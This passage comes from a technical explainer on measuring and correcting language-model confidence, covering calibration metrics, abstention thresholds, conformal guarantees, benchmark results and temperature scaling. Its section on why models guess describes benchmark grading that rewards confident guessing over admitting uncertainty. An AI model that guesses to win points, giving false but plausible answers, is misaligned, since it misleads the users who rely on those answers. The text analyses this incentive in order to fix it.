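
Brier = (1/N) Σ (c<sub>i</sub> − o<sub>i</sub>)²

A lower Brier score is better. For Model A the sum is 48 × 0.1² + 12 × 0.9² + 20 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6² = 20.6, which gives a score of 0.206. Model B scores 0.2176, so Model A does slightly better by this measure.

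The log score is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, which is c<sub>i</sub> for a right answer and 1 − c<sub>i</sub> for a wrong one. With natural logarithms, Model A scores 0.612 and Model B 0.627. The log score differs most from the Brier score on confident errors. A wrong answer at 0.99 adds 0.98 to the Brier sum but 4.6 to the log sum, and a wrong answer at exactly 1 makes the log score infinite. Anyone who uses the log score with a model that often states 100% has to cap its confidence just below 1.

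Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets the best expected score by stating its real probability of being right. Suppose this probability is p and the model states c. Its expected Brier score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on c, and (c − p)² is zero only when c equals p. So stating anything other than the forecaster's real probability makes the expected score worse, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 0.9 raises it to 0.25.

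Other penalties that look reasonable lack this property. With the plain distance |c − o|, a model with a 0.7 chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty. With the cubed distance, the same model would minimize its average penalty by understating its chance as about 0.60. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) derives the exact condition for a penalty of this type to be proper, and shows that making it steeper for larger gaps is not enough.

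The Brier score mixes calibration with discrimination, but a formula that Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates them:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Group the answers by confidence. Let group k have n<sub>k</sub> answers, confidence c<sub>k</sub> and accuracy a<sub>k</sub>, and let a be the overall accuracy.

- Reliability is Σ (n<sub>k</sub>/N)(c<sub>k</sub> − a<sub>k</sub>)², the squared calibration gap. For Model A it is 0.6 × 0.1² + 0.4 × 0.1² = 0.010. Despite the name, lower is better.
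- Resolution is Σ (n<sub>k</sub>/N)(a<sub>k</sub> − a)², or how much accuracy varies between the groups. For Model A it is 0.6 × 0.12² + 0.4 × 0.18² = 0.0216.
- Uncertainty is a(1 − a), which is 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.2176 for both models.

Model A's score is therefore 0.010 − 0.0216 + 0.2176 = 0.206. Overconfidence worsens the score by 0.010, and separating a group with 80% accuracy from one with 50% improves it by 0.0216. Model B has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its score equals the uncertainty term, 0.2176.

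A model that states its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question gets a Brier score equal to the uncertainty term, so a useful score has to be lower than that. Model A's score is about 5% lower. The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores hard to compare across tests of different difficulty. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.95 scores 0.0475, far better than Model A, even though its stated confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

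### AUROC

AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one, uses only the order of the confidence scores. Ties count as half:

AUROC = P(c<sub>right</sub> > c<sub>wrong</sub>) + ½ P(c<sub>right</sub> = c<sub>wrong</sub>)

Model A's 68 right and 32 wrong answers make 2,176 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 20 = 960 of them, the two tie in 976, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 240. The AUROC counts each tie as half, so it is (960 + 488) / 2,176, or about 0.67. All of Model B's pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5.

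The name is short for area under the receiver operating characteristic, which is a curve. For every threshold, the curve plots the share of right answers above the threshold (the hit rate) against the share of wrong answers above it (the false-alarm rate). With a threshold between 0.6 and 0.9, Model A has a hit rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.38. Dimitriadis and Gneiting (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, recommend showing this curve beside a reliability diagram and a third plot, which shows overall performance and has an area under its curve equal to the Brier score.

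Because only the order counts, AUROC carries no information about calibration. If an engineer replaced Model A's 0.9 with 0.8 and its 0.6 with 0.5, its calibration would become perfect while its AUROC stayed the same:

| | ECE | Brier score | Log score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.206 | 0.612 | 0.67 |
| Model A with corrected values | 0 | 0.196 | 0.578 | 0.67 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.2176 | 0.627 | 0.50 |

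Model B is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every answer the same confidence score, so its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Replacing that score with a different one would not change this.

### The mix of easy and hard questions

AUROC depends on the test as well as on the model. Rahnev and Fleming (2019), in *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability*, give an extreme example from vision research. Half the images have full contrast, and the person gets them all right. The other half are invisible, so the person guesses and is right half the time. If the person is confident about every visible image and unsure about every invisible one, the AUROC is 0.83, even though they can't tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one. If all the images had the same medium contrast, the person might also be right 75% of the time, but would find it much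 harder to tell their right answers from their wrong ones.

In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) produced the same figure by simulating language models on 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers each. A score based only on each question's difficulty had an AUROC of 0.83 and an ECE of 0.01. Seo and colleagues measured cues in the question and found that real methods rely on difficulty too. Such a score is useful for choosing which questions to send to a reviewer, but it can't help choose between two answers to the same question. It may also do much worse in a product where all the questions are about equally hard. Computing AUROC separately for each subject or difficulty level shows how much of the overall AUROC comes from the mix of questions.

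### Separating self-monitoring from skill

A model's self-assessments can often match its results just because the model is usually right. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked models trivia questions and, in a separate conversation, whether they knew the answers. Gemini 3 Flash's "yes" or "no" matched its result 90.7% of the time, the highest rate of three commercial models. But it answered "yes" for about 97% of the questions it got right and 88% of those it got wrong.

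Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, can correct for this habit of saying yes. It converts the hit rate and the false-alarm rate to positions on a normal curve, written z, and subtracts the second from the first. On this measure Gemini 3 Flash scored lowest of the three, at 0.68, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.95 with only 81.9% agreement. The figures are approximate. Fleming and Lau (2014) warn in *How to measure metacognition* that the calculation assumes equally wide bell curves for right and wrong answers, an assumption that confidence data generally do not meet.

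Even with that correction, skill at the task affects the score. Someone who guesses at random between two options cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, however good their self-monitoring, because their right answers are all luck. Fleming and Lau recommend a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"), which takes skill into account as follows.

1. Measure skill on a task with two possible responses, such as deciding whether an image contains a target. Skill is d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where a hit is now a "yes" when the target is present and a false alarm is a "yes" when it is absent.
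2. Assume that each decision rests on a noisy signal from one of two bell curves whose centres are d′ apart. The theory then predicts how well confidence would separate right from wrong decisions if it used all of that signal.
3. Measure how well the actual confidence ratings separate them, and find the value of d′ at which an ideal observer would do equally well. This value is meta-d′.
4. Divide meta-d′ by d′. A ratio of 1 means that confidence used all the evidence behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.7 means that 30% of it was lost.

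The ratio is meant to correct for task difficulty, and in people it mostly does. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures on existing data. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, AUROC rose by an average of 2.3 standard deviations and meta-d′ by 2.5, while the ratio fell by only 0.2. Mixing difficulty levels can still raise the ratio, though. In Rahnev and Fleming's data from 31 people, it was 0.18 higher when they analysed all the contrast levels together than when they used only the most common one.

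The method is harder to apply to language models because they mostly answer open questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) points out that an open question involves no two-way decision from which to calculate d′. Treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives doesn't solve the problem, because d′ and meta-d′ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) reports ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. It calculates both quantities from confidence and correctness, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply, and it is unclear what the differences between those models mean.

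Cacioli instead measures the fraction of uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes, dividing the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness. The result is 0 for Model B and about 0.08 for Model A. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on trivia questions. The measure adjusts for overall accuracy but not for the mix of question difficulty. It ranked the four models in the same order as AUROC, so AUROC would have been enough for that comparison. Scores also varied by subject, with Gemma-2's ranging from 0.08 on science and technology to 0.28 on popular culture.

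### How bins, grading and round numbers distort the scores

ECE depends on where the bins begin and end. Suppose a model gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.72 and gets 45 right, then gives 50 answers a confidence of 0.78 and gets 30 right. With ten equal bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.7 and 0.8, where the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.75, so ECE is 0 even though the more confident answers were less accurate. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins and ECE is 0.18.

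Very narrow bins make a model look worse calibrated than it is. If each bin holds one answer, its accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and even a perfectly calibrated model that always states 0.7 gets an ECE of about 0.42. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the best number of bins changes with the number of answers, and that bins with equal numbers of answers usually give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) describes alternatives that don't use bins. Two ECE values are comparable only if they come from the same method.

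Grading errors can do more damage, because they affect every measure. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that random grading errors only add noise to AUROC and pull it towards 0.5, while errors that correlate with the confidence score favour some methods over others. Suppose a grader wrongly rejects ten of Model A's right answers. If seven of them had a confidence of 0.9 and three had 0.6, the same split as among all its right answers, the AUROC falls from 0.67 to 0.63. If all ten had 0.6, the AUROC rises to 0.77, and the model appears better at judging itself than it is.

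Answer length often causes this kind of correlation. Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low confidence scores, and some graders that count overlapping words also mark long answers down. When Santilli and colleagues used such graders, answer length predicted errors about as well as confidence methods did. When they used a language model as the grader, length predicted errors worst. Language models also agreed best with human graders on a sample of 450 answers. The researchers still recommend checking any such grader against people before using it on a new task, and they warn against using the same model to grade answers and produce confidence scores.

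In Cacioli's study, an automatic grader rejected right answers that appeared inside longer sentences, including 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Correcting the grading raised Mistral's measured accuracy from 43% to 56% and lowered its AUROC from 0.86, the highest of the four models, to 0.79, the third highest. An earlier version of the paper had reported a perfect inverse ranking, in which the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was. After the correction, this relationship weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on the other.

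Stated confidence is also hard to score because models use so few numbers. Dai and Wang asked six models for confidence from 0 to 100, and each model's three most common values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. When most answers share two or three values, a couple of bins determine almost the whole ECE, and most of the pairs of answers that AUROC compares are tied.

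### When the interpolation rule changes the ranking

Clustering has an even larger effect on the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a system rejects more of its least confident ones. A larger area under the curve is better. But a model that uses few confidence values has few thresholds, and so few points on its curve. The person computing the area has to choose whether to fill the gaps with straight lines (linear interpolation) or hold accuracy constant until the next threshold (stepwise interpolation).

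Model A's curve has two real points: 68% accuracy with nothing rejected, and 80% after rejecting the 40 answers at 0.6. Model B's has only the starting point, at 68%. By convention, both curves end at 100% accuracy when the system rejects everything. If straight lines join the points, the area is 0.836 for Model A and 0.840 for Model B, so Model B scores higher even though its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. This happens because the straight line includes a steady improvement in Model B's accuracy that no threshold can produce. With steps, the areas are 0.752 for Model A and 0.68 for Model B.

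Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found this reversal in real data. They ran five confidence methods with Qwen3-32B on four classification tasks, including labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The table gives the average area and rank under each rule.

| Method | Straight lines | Steps |
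|---|---|---|
| Output consistency, four samples | 0.808 (1st) | 0.683 (5th) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2nd) | 0.713 (4th) |
| Stated confidence for the two likeliest labels | 0.757 (3rd) | 0.731 (2nd) |
| Stated confidence, averaged over samples | 0.741 (4th) | 0.734 (1st) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5th) | 0.723 (3rd) |

Output consistency fell from best to worst because four samples allow at most four different scores. Token probability, which varies almost continuously, did not change. The top three methods under the stepwise rule are close together, so their order may not mean much, but output consistency fell a long way. Its AUROC of 0.57, the lowest of the five, also supports the stepwise result. This result is compatible with the good results for consistency on open questions, where answers can differ in many more ways than a choice between a few labels.

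Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend the stepwise rule because it reflects the thresholds a user can choose. On the film reviews, Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values. Rejecting 23.6% of its answers gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest, and the next threshold rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%, so a user who wanted 98% had to reject 39.7%. Weighting each digit of the stated confidence by its token probability produced hundreds of distinct values, which let the user reach 98% by rejecting 28.1%.

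### Confidence that changes with the wording but not the meaning

All the measures so far assess one score for each answer. They don't test whether the score would change if someone reworded the prompt, or whether it depends on the answer at all. Xia and colleagues propose three more measures, none of which requires knowing the right answer.

- Robustness asks whether confidence in an answer stays the same under reworded prompts. It is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores across prompts, averaged over questions.
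- Stability asks whether answers with the same meaning get the same confidence. It is 1 minus the standard deviation within the largest group of equivalent answers, again averaged over questions.
- Sensitivity asks whether answers with different meanings get different confidence. It compares the average difference in confidence between the largest and smallest groups with the average difference inside the largest one.

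They tested five methods on nine models with short factual questions, using GPT-4o to judge whether answers were right and whether they meant the same thing. Stated confidence was the least robust. For one answer from GPT-4o, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.95 across seven versions of the request, which changed the scale or the key word, or asked for phrases instead of numbers. P(True) had the best AUROC but was also sensitive to prompt wording, and its score for the same answer ranged from 0.38 to 1.00.

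Stated confidence often did not change when the meaning of the answer did. A Mistral model asked for the genre of *Amen*, a situation comedy, gave five different answers, including drama, rock and reggae, each with a stated confidence between 0.85 and 0.95. Only P(True) and token probability were more sensitive to changes in meaning than random numbers. A separately trained classifier had the best Brier score but was less sensitive than random numbers, which suggests that its scores depended mostly on the question rather than the answer.

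A good result on one of these measures can be misleading. A method that gives every answer 0.68 is perfectly robust and stable, but it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Rescaled token probabilities looked robust partly because they covered a narrow range. For the GPT-4o answer above, they stayed between 0.64 and 0.68, while the raw probabilities ranged from 0.80 to 1.00. Sensitivity counts any difference between answers, even when the wrong answer gets the higher score. It therefore makes sense to read the three measures together and use AUROC to check whether right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

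### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Are answers given 80% confidence right 80% of the time? | Reliability diagram, with ECE as a summary | The bins, and whether the confidence varies at all |
| Do right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones? | AUROC | Whether the test has the same mix of easy and hard questions as real use |
| Which of two methods gives better probabilities for the same answers? | Brier score or log score | The split into reliability and resolution, to see where the difference comes from |
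| Are there more confident errors than there should be? | Calibrated size ratio or log score | Answers at exactly 1, which neither can handle |
| How good is self-monitoring for this level of skill? | Meta-d′ divided by d′ | Whether the task has two possible responses and constant difficulty |
| How much accuracy does rejecting doubtful answers gain? | Area under the accuracy-rejection curve | Stepwise interpolation |
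| Would a reworded prompt change the confidence? | Robustness | The range of scores the method normally gives |
| Does the confidence depend on what the answer means? | Stability and sensitivity together | Whether the better answer gets the higher score |

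## Deciding when to answer, abstain or ask for help

A system can use a confidence score to decide whether to abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the question to a person or another system. The right threshold depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be compared with how useful a right one would be.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining scores 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

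p − c(1 − p) = (1 + c)p − c

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points and abstaining earns 0. If the system's answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score for answering is p − c(1 − p). This is above zero only when p is greater than c / (1 + c), so the system should answer when its confidence exceeds that value and abstain otherwise. If there is no penalty for a wrong answer, the threshold is 0 and the system should always answer. The threshold is 0.5 for c = 1, 0.75 for c = 3 and 0.9 for c = 9.

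The rule only works if the confidence is calibrated. Suppose c = 3 and a model's confidence runs ten percentage points too high. The model gives 100 answers a confidence of 0.80, which is above the threshold of 0.75, so the system releases them all. If 80 were right, they would earn 80 − 20 × 3 = 20 points. Only 70 are right, so they lose 20 points (70 − 30 × 3), and abstaining would have been better. The losses come only from answers with a stated confidence between 0.75 and 0.85, whose real chance of being right is below 0.75. An engineer who has measured the gap can raise the threshold to 0.85. If the gap varies by subject, each subject needs its own correction.

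Suppose a system can ask a reviewer who always finds the right answer, but each request deducts h points, so asking is worth 1 − h. Answering alone is better only when p is greater than 1 − h / (1 + c). With c = 3 and h = 0.4, the threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.9, and the system should send everything below 0.9 to the reviewer. If h is above 1, asking loses more points than a right answer earns, so the system should abstain rather than ask. A system can also show a doubtful answer along with its confidence, if people react sensibly to the number.

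### Risk-coverage curves

The exact value of c is often unknown. A risk-coverage curve shows the available trade-offs by plotting, for each threshold, the share of questions the system answers (coverage) and the share of those answers that are wrong (risk). An accuracy-rejection curve gives the same information by plotting accuracy against the share of questions the system declines to answer.

Model A, the overconfident model from the scoring examples, has two points on its curve: a risk of 0.20 at a coverage of 0.6, and 0.32 at full coverage. Model B gives every answer the same confidence, so it has only the second point.

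For any cost c, the average score per question is

coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × risk)

With c = 3, Model A scores 0.12 at a coverage of 0.6 and −0.28 at full coverage. Model B can only answer everything, which scores −0.28, or abstain on everything. With c = 1, Model A scores 0.36 at both coverage levels, because exactly half of its 40 doubtful answers are right.

A team with a limit on risk can choose the confidence threshold that gives the highest coverage within that limit. But the risk-coverage curve comes from a sample of questions, and a threshold chosen because it did well on that sample will probably do somewhat worse in use.

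### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Conformal methods allow for this when choosing the threshold. They need a calibration set of questions with known answers, none of which were used to build the confidence score.

*Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) reviews split conformal prediction, the standard version of the method. Each of n calibration cases gets a score for how unusual its true answer is under the model. For a tolerated error rate α, the cutoff is the score with rank (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, that is the 90th lowest score. If a new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff. The method works well when the model chooses among fixed labels, but it is harder to apply to open questions, where a right answer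 can have many wordings.

Conformal abstention applies the same reasoning to deciding whether to answer. One version works as follows, with 199 calibration questions and a limit of 5%.

1. The model answers all 199 questions, and a grader marks the answers.
2. For each possible threshold, count the wrong answers that the system would have released.
3. Add one to the count, in case the next question also produces a wrong answer, and divide by 200.
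4. Choose the lowest threshold from which the result stays at or below 0.05. This allows at most 9 wrong answers among the 199.

The system can then release wrong answers to at most 10 of 200 questions, including the next one. If all 200 come from the same source, the next question is no more likely than the others to be among those 10, so the chance of releasing a wrong answer to it is at most 5%.

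Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) tested conformal abstention on questions that models answered from memory (*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*). The method kept the error rate within a chosen limit. On a dataset with long responses, it abstained less often than methods based on token probabilities, and on short trivia answers it did about as well as they did.

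The 5% in the example is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 20% of questions, up to a quarter of its answers could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* instead aims to limit the error rate among the answers the system gives, which is usually what a user cares about.

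The guarantee depends on the calibration questions and the new ones being drawn from the same distribution. In *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024), the calibration pairs are a sample from the true data distribution. A threshold calibrated on trivia carries no guarantee for medical questions, for a new version of the model, or when users look for questions that make the model fail. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) addresses such cases with a method for partial feedback on the answers and for questions that arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary.

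Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average error rate across all answers. Suppose 95% of the questions to a tax assistant are about salaries, and it answers 2% of those wrongly. The other 5% are about trusts, and it answers 60% of those wrongly. Its overall error rate is 4.9%, which is within the limit, but someone who asks about a trust is more likely than not to get a wrong answer.

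The guarantee also covers only what the grader counts as wrong. It holds even if the confidence score is useless, because the threshold then rises until the system declines to answer almost everything.

### Why models guess

Language models often guess when they could abstain. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, "if you know", and got three different wrong dates. They trace such false but plausible answers, known as hallucinations, to two stages of training.

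Kalai and colleagues prove that the first stage, learning to predict text, leads to errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model's rate of false statements is at least about twice its error rate at sorting true statements from false ones. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

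This extends an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework, a "fact" is anything the source of the training text could produce, whether or not it is true. The 2025 version starts by dividing statements into valid ones and errors.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this:

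1. After the first stage, there are questions on which the model is unsure.
2. A guess at such a question has some chance of being right.
3. Most major benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know".
4. A guess therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. This is the threshold rule with c = 0.
5. Developers train and choose models to do well on these benchmarks.
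6. Post-training therefore favours models that guess.

To check the third premise, "Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten popular benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scale may rate "I don't know" below an answer containing false details.

Two hypothetical models both know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first declines to answer the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 4 of them right.

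| Cost of a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (usual grading) | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

The first four premises are solid, since the fourth is simple arithmetic and anyone can check how a benchmark awards points. The fifth and sixth are plausible but less certain. The argument shows the best strategy for a model taking these tests, but it doesn't show that the tests caused the guessing. A direct test would be to train the same model under two grading rules and compare how often each version guesses.

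### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a sentence to each benchmark question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t / (1 − t) points, a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. This applies the threshold rule in reverse, choosing the threshold first and calculating the penalty from it. For t = 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3, although the paper's text gives 2.

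Exams for people have used similar penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT. Two details of the proposal matter:

- **The question states the threshold.** If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does better under some penalties and a bold one under others. If the penalty is in the question, one policy is best for all of them, which is to answer whenever the probability of being right is above t. A tester can check for this by varying t and seeing whether the model's accuracy and error rate change as they should.
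- **The penalty goes into existing benchmarks.** Kalai and colleagues name SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix software bugs. They argue that a few extra tests for hallucination would have little influence while the main benchmarks still reward guessing.

One objection is that a model can follow the instruction only if it has a usable estimate of its chance of being right and acts on it. The small models that Ghosh and colleagues tested often failed to do this, and declined to answer some questions even when their stated confidence was far above the threshold. A stated penalty removes a reason to guess, but it doesn't improve the estimate. Developers can work on the estimate separately, for example by rewarding calibrated answers during training.

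The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would match the harm a mistake causes, but Kalai and colleagues consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept arbitrary or even random thresholds as long as the question states them.

They also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" treats a small slip like a dangerous error and leaves out responses that hedge, omit a doubtful detail or ask the user for clarification. A biography with one false date is hard to place in any of the three groups.

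Kalai and colleagues argue that even when a model can search the web, the usual grading still rewards a guess whenever the search finds nothing conclusive.

### Where current models stand

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, does penalise wrong answers. Its current version has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the procedure. Models answer from memory, without search. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model marks each response as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. The main measures are:

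- Accuracy = right / all questions
- Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)
- Net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so the best confidence threshold is 0.5. The prompt doesn't mention this number, and a model that took "confident" to mean 90% sure would lose points. Kalai and colleagues want explicit thresholds to prevent this confusion.

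When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, tied for the highest accuracy, but its hallucination rate was 81%. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth.

Scores have risen a great deal since then, even though the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy. These are the leading results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with each model's reasoning setting in brackets:

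| Measure | Leading model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% |
| Net score | Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 got 12% of all questions wrong (its 79% accuracy minus its 67% net score) and declined or partly answered another 9%. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12 / 21, or about 57%. This is much higher than Gemini's 4%, but the rate excludes the 79% of questions that Claude answered correctly.

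For the previous model, Claude Fable 5.1, Artificial Analysis (2026) also published the share of questions attempted, so readers can tell declined questions from partly right answers. These results come from the older set of questions.

1. It attempted 93.4% of the questions, so it declined 6.6%.
2. It was right on 67.2%, which leaves 32.8% not right.
3. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, so it was wrong on 0.726 × 32.8 = 23.8% of all questions.
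4. The remaining 2.4% were partly right.

Claude Fable 5 had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, so the same calculation gives 22.0% wrong answers. Fable 5.1's shares of right and wrong answers were both 1.8 percentage points higher, so the net score was unchanged. With c = 3, the same change would have lowered the net score by 3.6 points.

The penalty for a wrong answer also affects the choice between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2, at different settings, has the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64, so Gemini at its medium setting scored at most 64. Since its hallucination rate was 4%, its accuracy was at most about two-thirds, and it declined or partly answered around a third of the questions or more. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, Fable's score falls to 79 − 3 × 12 = 43, and Gemini would beat it by answering half the questions correctly.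 It may well do so, since Artificial Analysis lists the model's high setting as the leader on AA-Omniscience at its launch in October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Artificial Analysis also attributes part of a related model's improvement to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026).

### Why a tiny model can have a low hallucination rate

LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis ranked an even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, first, at 1%. Small models know fewer facts, and Artificial Analysis (2026) reports a strong relationship between size and accuracy among models with downloadable weights.

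A model can get a low hallucination rate without knowing much, because the rate leaves out right answers and falls with every question the model declines. For example, a model that declines 90 of 100 questions, gets 2 right and gets 8 wrong has a hallucination rate of 8/98, or about 8%, although 80% of its answers are wrong. Its poor performance is visible in its accuracy of 2% and net score of −6.

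A model with low accuracy could still be useful if it declines the questions it would get wrong. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate may suit systems that pass declined questions to a search tool. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. A tester can check whether a model declines the right questions by making it answer the ones it declined and counting how many it gets right.

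The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to the 9% of questions it declined or partly answered, it would still be wrong on 12% of all questions, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 100%. This affects the company's Intelligence Index, in which accuracy has a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (1 minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. Together, the two add about 10.04 points to Fable's index score. If Fable correctly answered another 1% of the questions instead of declining them, they would add 10.00.

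## Improving a model's confidence by correction and training

If a model's answers are right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9, an engineer can replace 0.9 with 0.8. The easiest way to improve confidence is to learn such a correction from questions with known answers and apply it to every later score, without changing the model. Training the model takes far more work, but it can help where the original confidence contains too little information for a correction to work.

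### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

A model that chooses among fixed options computes a raw score for each one, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every logit z<sub>k</sub> by the same number T before the conversion:

p<sub>k</sub> = exp(z<sub>k</sub> / T) / Σ exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

The same formula makes sampling more or less random, but here the engineer fits T to data and uses it only to compute confidence. A T above 1 makes the model less confident. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) point out that raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1 has the same effect, so the logits aren't needed. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 become 0.69, 0.21 and 0.10.

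Platt scaling corrects a single score z with two numbers, a scale a and a shift b:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

For a stated confidence c, a natural score is z = log(c / (1 − c)), with c capped just below 1. Temperature scaling with two options is Platt scaling without the shift (b = 0 and a = 1/T), as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains. In both methods, the engineer picks the parameter values that give the best log score on a calibration set the model did not train on.

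Model A from the scoring examples gave 60 answers a confidence of 0.9 and 40 answers a confidence of 0.6. In the first group 80% were right, and in the second 50%. The scores z are 2.20 and 0.41. Platt scaling fits a = 0.77 and b = −0.31, which turns 0.9 into 0.8 and 0.6 into 0.5, so the calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.10 to 0. Temperature scaling does a little worse, because the best temperature, T = 1.64, gives confidences of 0.79 and 0.56 and an ECE of 0.03. No temperature can bring 0.6 down to 0.5, since that would need a score of 0 and dividing a positive score by T leaves it positive.

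Both formulas turn a higher score into a higher confidence (as long as a is positive), so the order of the answers doesn't change and Model A's AUROC stays at 0.67. For the same reason, neither correction helps much when a model gives nearly every answer the same score, as GPT-4o did in Voss's test. A correction would lower nearly all of GPT-4o's scores to about 76%, which would match its actual accuracy but would not help anyone choose which answers to check.

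Temperature scaling preserves the order of the options within a question, so the model's answer never changes. With more than two options, however, it can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence, which can shift AUROC slightly. Suppose the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 for one question and 0.58, 0.42 and 0 for another. With T = 2, the top probabilities become 0.46 and 0.54, so the second answer now ranks higher.

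Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that temperature scaling was often the most effective of the corrections they compared on image and text classifiers. It has few ways to go wrong because it has only one number to fit, but two problems are common:

- **The calibration set is too small to contain errors.** If the model gets every calibration question right, the best fit is a temperature of zero, which makes it certain of everything. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never raise confidence.
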